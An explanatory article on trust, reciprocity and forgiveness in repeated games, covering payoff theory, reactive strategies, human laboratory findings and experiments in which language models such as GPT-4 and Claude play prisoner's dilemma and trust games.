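# Trust, reciprocity and forgiveness of language-model agents in repeated games

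## What do trust, reciprocity and forgiveness mean in a repeated game?

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice many times and can see what the others did before. Game theorists, who study decisions whose outcome depends on other people's decisions, use such games as small models of ongoing dealings, such as those between a customer and a shop, two firms that set prices, or two states that arm or disarm. Researchers have recently put language models into the same games. A language model is a program, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) argue that it is worth knowing how these programs behave when the other side cooperates and when it does not, because they will deal with people and with one another frequently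 and repeatedly.

In these experiments, trust means handing something over in the hope of a return that nobody can enforce. Reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner has behaved, and it is direct if the behaviour was towards oneself. Forgiveness means cooperating with a partner who has just failed to cooperate. Researchers measure each as an amount of money or the frequency of a move, so they can apply the terms to a program as well as to a person without implying any feeling.

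### The two games

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles like the prisoner's dilemma at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the name and a story about a prosecutor who invites two prisoners to confess. In the general form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each receives R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator receives S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who ran computer tournaments of the game around 1980, used T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and many later experiments have used the same values.

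| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 for the player, 3 for the partner | 0 for the player, 5 for the partner |
| **Player defects** | 5 for the player, 0 for the partner | 1 for the player, 1 for the partner |

If the points are dollars, a player who defects earns $5 instead of $3 against a cooperating partner, and $1 instead of $0 against a defecting one, so defecting is better in both cases. But if both players reason this way, each earns $1 when each could have earned $3. Researchers usually add the condition 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that a pair earns more by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other.

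The trust game splits the exchange into two steps and lets the players choose amounts. Suppose the sender has $10 and passes on $6. The experimenter triples the $6, so the receiver holds $18 and decides how much to return. If the receiver returns $9, the sender finishes with $13 and the receiver with $9. If the receiver returns nothing, the sender has only the $4 it kept. A receiver who cares only about money keeps the $18. A sender who foresees this passes on nothing, so the players forgo the $12 that tripling would have added. Researchers measure trust by the share sent and reciprocity by the share returned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the trust game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move one after the other if the sender may pass on only everything or nothing and the receiver may return only two thirds or nothing.

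### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet round after round and see each other's past moves. Defecting now may lower a player's later payoffs, so the simple argument for defecting no longer holds. It holds again if both players know which round is the last.

In a game of ten rounds, nothing follows round 10, so nobody can reward or punish what happens in it, and both players defect as they would in a single game. In round 9, both know that round 10 will bring mutual defection whatever they do. Cooperating in round 9 therefore gains them nothing, so they defect there too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round in turn.

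The argument holds only if each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Each must also remain certain after a run of mutual cooperation that, on the argument's own premises, could never have happened. A slight suspicion that the partner might not defect throughout can make it rational to cooperate for much of the game, and people in long games with a fixed end often cooperate until the last few rounds. The argument still matters for interpreting experiments, because a player who defects throughout ten announced rounds may simply be following the textbook. The defections are then poor evidence of how that player would treat a partner in an open-ended relationship.

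When the ending is uncertain, the induction has no known last round to start from. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance that another round follows the present one. Whether cooperation can hold now depends on how the partner would respond to a defection. The harshest response is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. A player facing a grim-trigger partner can expect the following totals.

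Cooperating throughout: R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1−δ)

Defecting now and ever after: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1−δ)

Cooperation is at least as good if R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ). Multiplying by (1−δ) gives R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With the usual payoffs this is (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.5 both plans are worth 6 points. At δ = 0.95 cooperation is worth 60 points and defection 24, while at δ = 0.3 cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4. Postponing the defection does not help, because the calculation is the same in every round until somebody defects. So when δ is at least 0.5, two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

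Milder punishment sustains cooperation only at a higher δ. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. The partner can defect and earn 5 points, cooperate in the next round and earn 0 while tit-for-tat returns the defection, and then repeat the cycle. This earns more than steady cooperation unless δ is at least (T−R)/(R−S), which is 2/3 here.

A high δ makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium at any δ, and a family of results called the folk theorem shows that when δ is high enough, almost any level of cooperation, from none to full, can be sustained in equilibrium. The outcome depends on the players' strategies.

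### A strategy as two numbers

A strategy may depend on everything that has happened so far, so there are far too many to study one at a time. A common simplification is to consider only strategies that respond to the partner's last move. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, call these strategies reactive. Each can be described by two probabilities. The reciprocation rate p is the probability that the player cooperates after the partner cooperated, and the forgiveness rate q is the probability that the player cooperates after the partner defected. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call the two traits reciprocity and forgiveness, and use the difference p − q to measure how strongly a player's behaviour depends on the partner's.

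Each reactive strategy is a point (p, q) in a square. The unconditional cooperator is at (1,1) and the player who always defects is at (0,0). For both, p − q is zero, so neither responds to what its partner does. Tit-for-tat is at (1,0), where p − q has its maximum value of 1. Generous tit-for-tat is at (1,q), on the edge between tit-for-tat and the unconditional cooperator. It always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and it also cooperates after a fraction q of defections.

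Experimenters estimate these rates by counting. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) defines forgiveness as the fraction of the opponent's defections that a player follows with cooperation in the next round, so a player who cooperates after two of eight defections scores 0.25. This fraction can't be calculated if the opponent never defects, so many experiments use a scripted opponent, which follows a fixed rule that includes defections.

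Grim trigger has no place in the square because its p changes during the game. Suppose the partner defects in round 5 and cooperates again in round 6. In round 7 a tit-for-tat player cooperates but a grim-trigger player defects, although it answered every cooperation before round 5 with cooperation. Its p is therefore 1 early in the game and 0 afterwards. The rule is usually worded in terms of whether the partner has ever defected, which requires memory of the whole game. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) expresses it with less memory by including the player's own last move. Grim trigger is then (1,0,0,0), where the numbers are the probabilities of cooperating after both cooperated, after only the partner defected, after only the player defected, and after both defected. A player that defected in the last round always defects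 again, so the punishment never stops.

Against a scripted opponent that defects in round 1 and cooperates from then on, a grim-trigger player cooperates in round 1 and defects in every later round. Its measured p and q are both 0, the same as for a player who always defects, so only the first move distinguishes the two players.

### One accidental defection

The strategies differ most visibly after a mistake. Game theorists call it noise when a player might make the opposite of the intended move. If Ann and Ben have cooperated for two rounds and Ann defects by accident in round 3, she gets 5 and he gets 0.

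If both play tit-for-tat, in round 4 Ben copies Ann's defection and Ann copies his cooperation. In round 5 Ann copies his defection and Ben copies her cooperation. They keep alternating, so each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A further accident may restore cooperation or lock them into mutual defection (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015, *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*). If accidents keep occurring, even rarely, each player's long-run average is (5+3+1+0)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both chose by tossing a coin.

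If both play grim trigger, Ben defects from round 4 onwards and Ann from round 5 at the latest. Each then earns 1 point per round for the rest of the game.

If both play generous tit-for-tat with q = 1/3, Ben forgives the accident with probability 1/3, and both go back to cooperating. Otherwise he retaliates, and Ann forgives his retaliation with probability 1/3. Each retaliation therefore has a 2/3 chance of leading to another, and the expected number of retaliations is 2/3 + (2/3)² + (2/3)³ + … = 2. The pair earns 5 points instead of 6 in any round with a single defection, so they lose about 3 points in total, including the point lost in the accidental round. The tit-for-tat pair loses 1 point per round indefinitely, and the grim-trigger pair loses 4 per round.

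Two unconditional cooperators recover even faster, in the next round. The table shows what they give up for this speed, and its last two columns list long-run averages in points per round.

| Strategy | p | q | Each of two such players, after one accident | A permanent defector playing against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 1 (no cooperation to lose) | 1 |
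| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| Grim trigger | not fixed | not fixed | 1 | 1 |

### How much forgiveness is too much

The value 1/3 comes from a formula that Per Molander published in 1985 and that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund arrived at again in 1992:

q = min{1 − (T−R)/(R−S), (R−P)/(T−P)}

It gives the highest forgiveness rate at which a partner still has nothing to gain from defecting, in a game so long that only the average payoff per round matters. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) proves that, against a player who reacts only to the partner's last move, the partner always has a best response that involves no randomness and depends only on the partner's own last move. Checking the rate therefore only requires comparing steady cooperation with two other plans, always defecting and alternating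 between defection and cooperation.

A permanent defector meets cooperation with probability q and so averages 5q + 1(1−q) = 1 + 4q. This exceeds 3, the reward for steady cooperation, only if q is above 1/2, which is the second term of the formula. An alternating partner gets 5 in each round of defection and an average of 3q in each round of cooperation, or (5 + 3q)/2 overall. This exceeds 3 as soon as q is above 1/3, which is the first term. The lower limit decides. A player who forgave half of all defections would be safe from a permanent defector, yet would hand an alternating partner 3.25 points a round. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints the same formula but puts the result for these payoffs at 25%, which appears to be a slip.)

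Nowak and Sigmund also reached the figure by simulation, as Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe. The simulation started with 99 random reactive strategies and one close to tit-for-tat, at (0.99, 0.01), and the more successful strategies spread. At first the strategy nearest to always defecting seemed about to displace the rest. The strategy close to tit-for-tat then overtook it, and in the end the strategy closest to (1, 1/3) replaced all the others.

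This result is limited to reactive strategies. When Nowak and Sigmund let players also take their own last move into account, win-stay, lose-shift, written (1,0,0,1), usually prevailed instead. This rule cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round. The result also requires noise to be fairly rare. When close to half of all moves are accidents, a player can learn almost nothing about the partner from the partner's last move, and defecting is the better policy.

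### How a language model is made to play

Researchers have a language model play one of these games by describing the game in text. In the prompt, Akata and colleagues write out the payoff table as rules in plain sentences, add a record of the rounds played so far, and ask which option the player chooses. The model returns a single token (a word or part of a word), which the program running the experiment reads as the move. The partner, which may be another model or a scripted opponent, chooses without seeing that reply. The program then adds both moves and both scores to the record and sends the longer prompt for the next round, until ten rounds have been played. The model has no information about earlier rounds except what is in the prompt. A trust game can use the same procedure, with an amount of money as the reply.

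The wording of the prompt can change how a model plays. Akata and colleagues called the two options F and J so that a loaded word such as "defect" would not influence the answer. They also reran games with other labels, a different order of options, and dollars or coins instead of points. Singh and colleagues named the game in their prompt, which begins, "You are playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma game against an opponent." They warn that a prompt praising defection would heavily bias the data, and they chose the most consistent of several versions they tried in a pilot study. Naming the game also carries a risk, because a model's training text contains a great deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma and the model may reproduce the textbook answer. Neutral labels make this less likely but cannot exclude it, since the payoffs are still recognisable.

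Experimenters must also decide how the game ends. Singh and colleagues ran one set of games with 50 rounds, announced in advance, and another in which each round had a 0.05 chance of being the last. The open-ended games last 20 rounds on average and have δ = 0.95, well above the level at which grim trigger and tit-for-tat can both sustain cooperation. Backward induction applies only to the 50-round games.

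The meaning of a forgiveness rate also depends on how random the model's replies are. Akata and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, to 0, so the same prompt gets essentially the same reply each time. A forgiveness rate of 1/3 at that setting would mean that the model cooperates after some histories and defects after others, rather than forgiving any given defection one time in three. Singh and colleagues instead played each pairing with 20 random seeds to capture the variation in replies.

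Finally, the prompt contains the whole history, so a model can respond to more than the partner's last move, and p and q can only summarise its behaviour. Glynatsi and colleagues analyse longer memory in the donation game, a simple prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs c and gives the partner a larger benefit b. If a player counts the partner's defections over the last n rounds, its highest safe probability of cooperating falls by c/(nb) with each defection. Such a player can cooperate almost as often after a single defection and still cooperate much less after several.

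### Why exchange needs both conditionality and forgiveness

A buyer takes a delivery from the same supplier every month and pays in advance. If the buyer keeps paying no matter what arrives, the supplier saves money by sending poor goods. Wolfe and Plotkin derive the exact condition for the donation game: a player gains from cooperating more often only if the partner's p − q is greater than c/b. If proper goods cost the supplier an extra $2 a month (c) and the buyer's continued custom is worth $5 a month to the supplier (b), the buyer's p − q must exceed 0.4. A buyer who always stays after a good delivery (p = 1) and stays after 80% of bad ones (q = 0.8) has a p − q of only 0.2, so the supplier profits more by sending poor goods.

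But a delivery can also be late by accident, such as when a lorry breaks down. A buyer who leaves for good after the first late delivery deters cheating very well, but will eventually lose every supplier, since any long relation contains an accident sooner or later. The same problem arises between strangers if buyers learn of a supplier's lapse from a published record. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, there is fairly little room between failing to deter cheating and losing suppliers over accidents: p should be close to 1, and q should be above 0 but no higher than 1/3.

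## How do people trust, retaliate and forgive in these games?

Economists have long had people play these games in laboratories for real money. The players are usually students who sit at computers and never learn who their partner is. They trust and cooperate more than purely selfish players would, but they differ a good deal from one another, and most of them behave differently when the rules change.

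### Trust between strangers

The trust game comes from an experiment that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe published in 1995. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) gives a human baseline for language models: on average, senders pass on about 50% of their money, and receivers return about 37% of the amount they get after it is tripled.

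Suppose the sender starts with $10 and both players follow these averages. The sender passes on $5, which the experimenter triples to $15. The receiver returns $5.55 and keeps $9.45, so the sender finishes with $10.55. The sender would break even if the receiver returned one third of the tripled money. The average return is slightly higher, so senders who trust a stranger make a small gain on average, which is 55 cents in this example.

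The averages depend on how the experimenter sets up the game. Johnson and Mislin's *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier analysis of 84 trust games, attributed about 40% of the variance in trust and 30% of the variance in trustworthiness to differences in protocol. *Trust games* reports that people send less if the experimenter pays only a random subset of them or if their partner is simulated. Language models usually play for imaginary money and often against a program, so half the endowment may be too high a baseline for comparison with them.

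### More rounds ahead, more cooperation

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) tested six versions of the iterated prisoner's dilemma by varying the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 32, 40 or 48) and the continuation probability (δ = 0.5 or 0.75). The other payoffs were fixed at T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. The 266 participants, all New York University undergraduates, each played one version between 23 and 77 times, with a randomly chosen partner for each new game.

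Grim trigger can sustain cooperation here only if δ is at least 0.72 for R = 32, 0.4 for R = 40 and 0.08 for R = 48. Cooperation is therefore impossible in equilibrium only in the version with δ = 0.5 and R = 32. Beginners hardly responded to whether cooperation was possible in equilibrium. In the opening round of their first game, 34% cooperated at R = 32 and 57% at R = 48, whichever δ applied. But they learned to cooperate less in the version where equilibrium rules it out, and the share who opened with cooperation there fell from 29% early in the session to under 6% after more than a hundred rounds. At δ = 0.75 and R = 48, 85% of opening moves across all games were cooperative.

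A cooperative equilibrium was not enough to produce cooperation, however. Someone who opens with cooperation may meet a partner who always defects, and the equilibrium condition does not account for the points lost this way. Economists therefore also check whether cooperation is risk dominant, meaning that grim trigger earns more than constant defection against a partner who is equally likely to be playing either. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, this requires a δ of at least 0.6 instead of 0.5. At δ = 0.55, grim trigger would earn an average of 3.9 points per game against such a partner, and constant defection 4.2. In the versions where cooperation was risk dominant, cooperative openings rose from 47% to 71% as players gained experience. Where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, they fell from 31% to 22%.

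*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) reports the same pattern in pooled data from 15 studies with 2,415 participants. People need practice before the prospect of further rounds has much effect on them. For one set of payoffs, the paper estimates that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperative openings from 49% to 62% in a person's first game, but from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth.

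### Inferring strategies from moves

Dal Bó and Fréchette used a technique now known as the Strategy Frequency Estimation Method to find out how people respond to their partners, which a cooperation rate does not show. The researcher lists candidate strategies and assumes that each person follows one of them throughout, apart from occasional mistakes. The researcher then calculates how probable each person's moves would be under each strategy.

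Suppose that in a five-round game the partner defects only in round 2 and the player defects only in round 3. Tit-for-tat predicts all five of the player's moves. Grim trigger predicts defection in rounds 3, 4 and 5, so it gets two moves wrong. If people make mistakes 10% of the time, the probability of this record is 0.9⁵ = 0.59 under tit-for-tat and 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.007 under grim trigger, which makes tit-for-tat 81 times as likely to produce it. A computer then searches for the share of each strategy in the group, and the rate of mistakes, that make the whole group's moves most probable.

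The method can't distinguish tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation if the partner never defects, and it can't assign a share to a strategy missing from the list. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) tested the method on simulated players whose strategies were known. The estimated shares were close to the true ones, though the method may miss strategies that fewer than 5% of players use.

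Dal Bó and Fréchette considered six candidate strategies and found that always defect and tit-for-tat together accounted for 80% of play late in the sessions. The share of grim trigger was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fudenberg and colleagues later re-estimated the shares from the same experiment with a longer list of strategies. The table shows their estimates for the last games of each session, next to the opening moves that Dal Bó and Fréchette recorded over all games.

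| δ | R | Cooperative opening moves | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 10% | 91% | 7% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 19% | 76% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 39% | 49% | 24% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 26% | 66% | 23% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 61% | 11% | 21% | 4% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 85% | 0% | 55% | 20% |

The share of students who always defected thus ranged from nearly everyone to nobody within one pool, depending only on δ and R. The remaining players mostly used strategies similar to tit-for-tat. At δ = 0.75 and R = 40, an estimated 35% kept defecting until their partner had cooperated twice in a row, and 22% defected only after two defections in a row. These estimates are rough because each version had only 38 to 50 players. For example, the 20% estimate for grim trigger has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

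### When a defection may be an accident

In those games every defection was deliberate. Fudenberg and colleagues added noise to see whether people would make allowances for accidents. They recruited 384 participants at Harvard and set δ at 7/8, so that games lasted about eight rounds. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had, so they could not tell an accident from an intended defection. Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment. Two other groups played the 8-point version, one with a reversal probability of 1/16 and the other with no noise.

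The researchers measured leniency and forgiveness. Leniency means cooperating right after the partner's first defection, when both players have cooperated until then. Its rate is the forgiveness rate q, measured at the first defection only. The researchers use "forgiveness" only for a return to cooperation by a player who has begun to punish. The first three rows of the table give percentages of decisions, and the others give estimated percentages of players. All the figures come from the 8-point version.

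| | No noise | Noise 1/16 | Noise 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Cooperates after the first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returns to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| *Players who always cooperate* | 24% | 0% | 6% |
| *Players who punish only after two or three defections* | 16% | 83% | 57% |
| *Tit-for-tat players* | 14% | 4% | 7% |
| *Grim-trigger players* | 15% | 3% | 4% |
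| *Players who always defect* | 7% | 5% | 23% |

Without noise, players immediately retaliated against most first defections, and few who had begun to punish went back to cooperating in the next round. In other noise-free experiments that Fudenberg and colleagues re-analysed, players were even less forgiving, cooperating after as few as 13% of first defections. With noise, the typical player overlooked one defection but punished two or three in a row. Fewer players were this patient when they had little reason to cooperate. When cooperating gave the partner only 3 points, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and an estimated 18% of players would overlook a first defection, compared with 60% or more in the other noisy treatments.

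People were more willing to overlook a first defection than to resume cooperating after they had punished. Across the three treatments with a cooperative equilibrium and an error rate of 1/8, they cooperated after 63% to 67% of first defections but returned to cooperation in only 18% to 33% of the rounds after they had punished. Some players used versions of grim trigger in which they cooperated until there had been two or three consecutive rounds with a defection, then never cooperated again. In the treatment where cooperating gave the partner 4 points, an estimated 46% of players used these versions.

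Many participants wrote afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error. Kindness seems to explain little of their patience, since participants who gave more money to a stranger at the end of the session were no more likely to overlook a first defection. With noise of 1/8, and when cooperating gave the partner 8 points, a player who retaliated only after two defections in a row could expect about 30 points per game against this population, compared with 24 for grim trigger and 21 for constant defection. FORRT's atlas of repeated experiments lists one replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful.

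These players do not fit the theoretical favourites well. The researchers found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift in the main treatments, although it usually prevailed in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. Generous tit-for-tat also explained less than strategies based on several past rounds. Such strategies complicate the use of a single forgiveness rate, q. Suppose a player defects only after two defections in a row. If a scripted opponent defects in four non-consecutive rounds, the player cooperates after each defection, and q is 1. If the opponent defects four times in a row, the player cooperates only after the first, and q is 0.25. The strategy is the same in both cases, so q values for people and for a model are comparable only if their opponents defected in the same pattern.

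### When people know which round is the last

An announced ending reduces cooperation, as backward induction predicts, but does not eliminate it. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) compared games that ended at random with games whose fixed length equaled the random games' expected length. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reprints his cooperation rates as a benchmark for language models.

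| Expected or fixed number of rounds | Random ending | Known ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 27% | 10% |
| 4 | 38% | 21% |

Uncertainty about the ending nearly tripled cooperation when games were expected to last two rounds. In single-round games, where the two conditions are effectively the same, cooperation rates were almost equal. Trust games show the same effect. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey describes an experiment in which Engle-Warnick and Slonim had people play 50 repeated trust games. In the last ten games, senders trusted more and receivers repaid more when the ending was random than when it was known.

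In games of known length, human cooperation falls mostly at the end. It declines over the rounds and typically reaches 10% to 20% in the last one, according to Affonso. Dal Bó and Fréchette, citing Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, consider a collapse at the end a hallmark of such games. In games that end at random, by contrast, a high probability of continuing (δ) raises mutual cooperation even in the round that turns out to be the last. A model that cooperates in an announced final round would be doing what only a minority of people do.

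### Which people to compare a model with

People therefore reciprocate using a mixture of strategies, whose proportions shift with noise and the game's horizon. A model that never cooperates again after one defection plays like about 15% of the people in Fudenberg and colleagues' noise-free game, but like only 3% or 4% of those who knew that accidents could happen. A model that defects in the last of ten announced rounds does what most people do, but defecting in the tenth round of an open-ended game with a high δ would set it apart from most experienced players.

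Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) found that people defected more and used grim trigger less when they expected longer interactions, even at the same rate of discounting. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) let pairs of people chat before every round. Tit-for-tat was their most common strategy, at 40%, but it was absent among people who chatted with a language model. Practice is harder to match than these conditions when comparing models with people. A model that starts from a fresh prompt has played no earlier games, so people's first games seem a suitable comparison. But its training data may include a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, so people's later games are also relevant.

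## Do language models trust a stranger and repay trust?

Early trust-game experiments with language models mostly studied the sender, whose transfer measures trust, rather than the receiver, whose return measures trustworthiness. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether GPT-4 and several weaker models could stand in for human participants in social science. They had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background, and had each model play the sender as each persona. The model had to write down its beliefs, desires and intentions before naming an amount. Playing one persona, GPT-4 wrote that it believed strongly in the goodness of humanity and sent all of its $10. Playing another, an analyst, it wrote that it knew nothing about the other player and sent $5. GPT-4 sent $6.9 on average,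 compared with $6.0 for people in an earlier laboratory study.

### Trust or generosity

A player might send a large amount out of generosity rather than trust, without hoping for anything back. To separate the two motives, economists use a version of the dictator game in which the experimenter still triples the transfer but the receiver can't return any of it, so whatever a player sends is a gift. If players send more in the trust game, the natural explanation is that they expect some of the extra money back.

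| Average sent from $10 | Trust game | Dictator game | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $6.0 | $3.6 | $2.4 |
| GPT-4 | $6.9 | $6.3 | $0.6 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do. Both sent less when a return became impossible, but people cut their transfers by 40% and GPT-4 by 9%. GPT-4's cut only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.05 in a one-tailed test). By this comparison, most of what looks like trust in GPT-4 would be generosity. Llama 2 13B, a much smaller model, did not send more when a return was possible.

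In one variant, a player could take a safe $10 or rely on a partner, which would bring $15 if the partner repaid and $8 if not. GPT-4 relied on the partner more often as the probability of repayment stated in the prompt rose, and its responses followed the human curve more closely than the other models' did. It was also more willing to rely on another player than on a lottery with the same odds. With the chance of success fixed at 46%, 72% of its personas would rely on the player and 21% would accept the lottery, compared with 54% and 29% of humans.

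The personas make all these results hard to interpret. A model playing a kind-hearted character may send a generous amount because the character would, which reveals little about how the model acts without a role. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), which uses a similar set-up, notes that the sender moves first and so can base its decision only on its persona. The written beliefs do not solve this problem. Xie and colleagues used them as evidence that the amounts were not random, but *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) objects that a model's stated reasoning is not a reliable guide to what produced its decision.

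Xie and colleagues also had 16 pairs of GPT-4 personas play the trust game repeatedly and looked for three patterns common among people: receivers usually return more than the sender gave up, the share returned stays roughly constant, and the amounts do not fluctuate much. The first two patterns appeared in 14 of the 16 pairs and the third in all of them. But two players who ignored each other and exchanged the same sums every round would show all three. Detecting reciprocity requires checking whether a change in one player's behaviour is followed by a change in the other's.

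### Human-like openings and unhuman repayment

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, made that comparison and also tested models without personas. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they typed the games into the public chat versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (now Gemini). The sender had 12 points and could send 0, 4, 8 or 12. Any points sent were tripled, as usual. The human data came from 82 women who had played the same games in an earlier experiment. The table shows behaviour in a single-round game and in the first round of a six-round game with the same partner.

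| | People | ChatGPT-4 | Claude | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent, single round | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Returned, single round | 17% | 32% | 23% | 27% |
| Sent, first of six rounds | over 60% | about 50% | over 60% | about 50% |
| Returned, first of six rounds | 34% | 51% | 21% | 17% |

The returned shares can't be compared directly with the human average of 37% in other trust games, because here the receiver also starts with 12 points and the percentage covers everything the receiver holds. If the sender passes on 4 points, the receiver has 12 + 12 = 24. Returning 17% of that gives the sender about 4 points, just enough to break even. Returning 32%, as ChatGPT-4 did on average, gives the sender almost 8.

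In the single-round game, all three models sent about as much as people did and repaid more generously than people. The differences were larger in the six-round game. People doubled the share they returned when they knew they would meet the same partner again. ChatGPT-4 also returned more but did not send more, while Bard returned less than it had in the single-round game.

The models differed from people even more in later rounds. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, people raised their next transfer by about 14 points. ChatGPT-4 and Bard showed no detectable response, and Claude lowered its transfer by about 2 points. Receivers generally reacted less strongly than senders. When the sender's transfer rose by 10 points, people returned about 3 points more, Claude returned 1 point more, and the other two barely changed what they returned. In another version of the game, the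 players rolled a die after each round and stopped early if it showed a six. Some of the models' small responses changed size or even direction in that version, so Ou and colleagues regard them as random rather than as a stable trait.

This explains how the first moves could look human when the repayment did not. Sending half is a reasonable opening even if the player knows nothing about the partner. Repayment in a repeated game depends on how the partner has behaved and how many rounds remain, and people adjusted to both. But the experiment may exaggerate the difference between the chatbot and people. In each request, the chatbot played both sides of five complete games, and it might have responded more to its partner if it had received one round at a time. The human comparison group is also small and entirely female.

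The same experiment also tested the effect of personas. The researchers told each chatbot to play as a selfish or an unselfish person, and classified the human participants by how much they had given away in a separate dictator game. In single-round games, selfish people returned 18% and unselfish people 20%. ChatGPT-4 returned 7% as a selfish player and 50% as an unselfish one, while Claude returned nothing as a selfish player and about 38% as an unselfish one. The gap between personas was thus much larger than the gap between the two groups of people. Changing the persona altered the amounts 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the model did. The detailed personas used by Xie and colleagues may well have made GPT-4 look more trusting than it is by default, since its median transfer with them was 70%, close to the 73% that ChatGPT-4 sent here when told to be unselfish.

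### Repaying a cooperator and a defector

A receiver in the trust game responds to a larger or smaller gift, but never to an outright defection. The sequential prisoner's dilemma includes that case, since the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation* (Bauer, Liebich and colleagues, 2023) used a version in which each player earns 30 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator 5. In a single prompt, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 what they would do as first player and how they would respond to each possible move as second player. They ran the prompt 200 times per model. The human figures come from an earlier study of the same game.

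| Share who cooperate | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first player | 57% | 24% | 88% |
| As second player, after cooperation | 47% | 65% | 93% |
| As second player, after defection | 16% | 69.5% | 68.5% |

GPT-4 almost always repaid cooperation, which makes it more trustworthy than the people in this game. It also cooperated after most defections. It cooperated unconditionally in 64% of its runs and matched the first player's move in 29%. Among people, 9% cooperated unconditionally and 38% matched the first player's move. GPT-3.5 cooperated slightly more often after a defection than after cooperation.

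These response rates determine whether a selfish first player should cooperate or defect. Against the human second players, the two choices earn about the same on average: 0.47 × 30 + 0.53 × 5 = 16.8 points for cooperating and 0.16 × 50 + 0.84 × 10 = 16.4 for defecting. Against GPT-4, cooperating earns 28.3 points and defecting 37.4. Both cooperators and defectors therefore earn more against GPT-4 than against humans, but defectors gain more. Even if GPT-4 reciprocated every time, a cooperator would earn only 30 points, still less than the defector's 37.4.

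GPT-4's own first moves are also hard to explain as trust. In the same prompt, it had to estimate how often a human second player would cooperate. Its estimates averaged 65% after cooperation and 59% after defection, though the true rate after defection was only 16%. If its estimates were right, cooperating first would earn about 21 points and defecting about 34, yet GPT-4 cooperated in 88% of its runs. Its expectations mattered somewhat, because it cooperated first more often in runs where it gave a higher estimate of repayment. But hope of profit can't account for most of its cooperation, much as the dictator game suggested.

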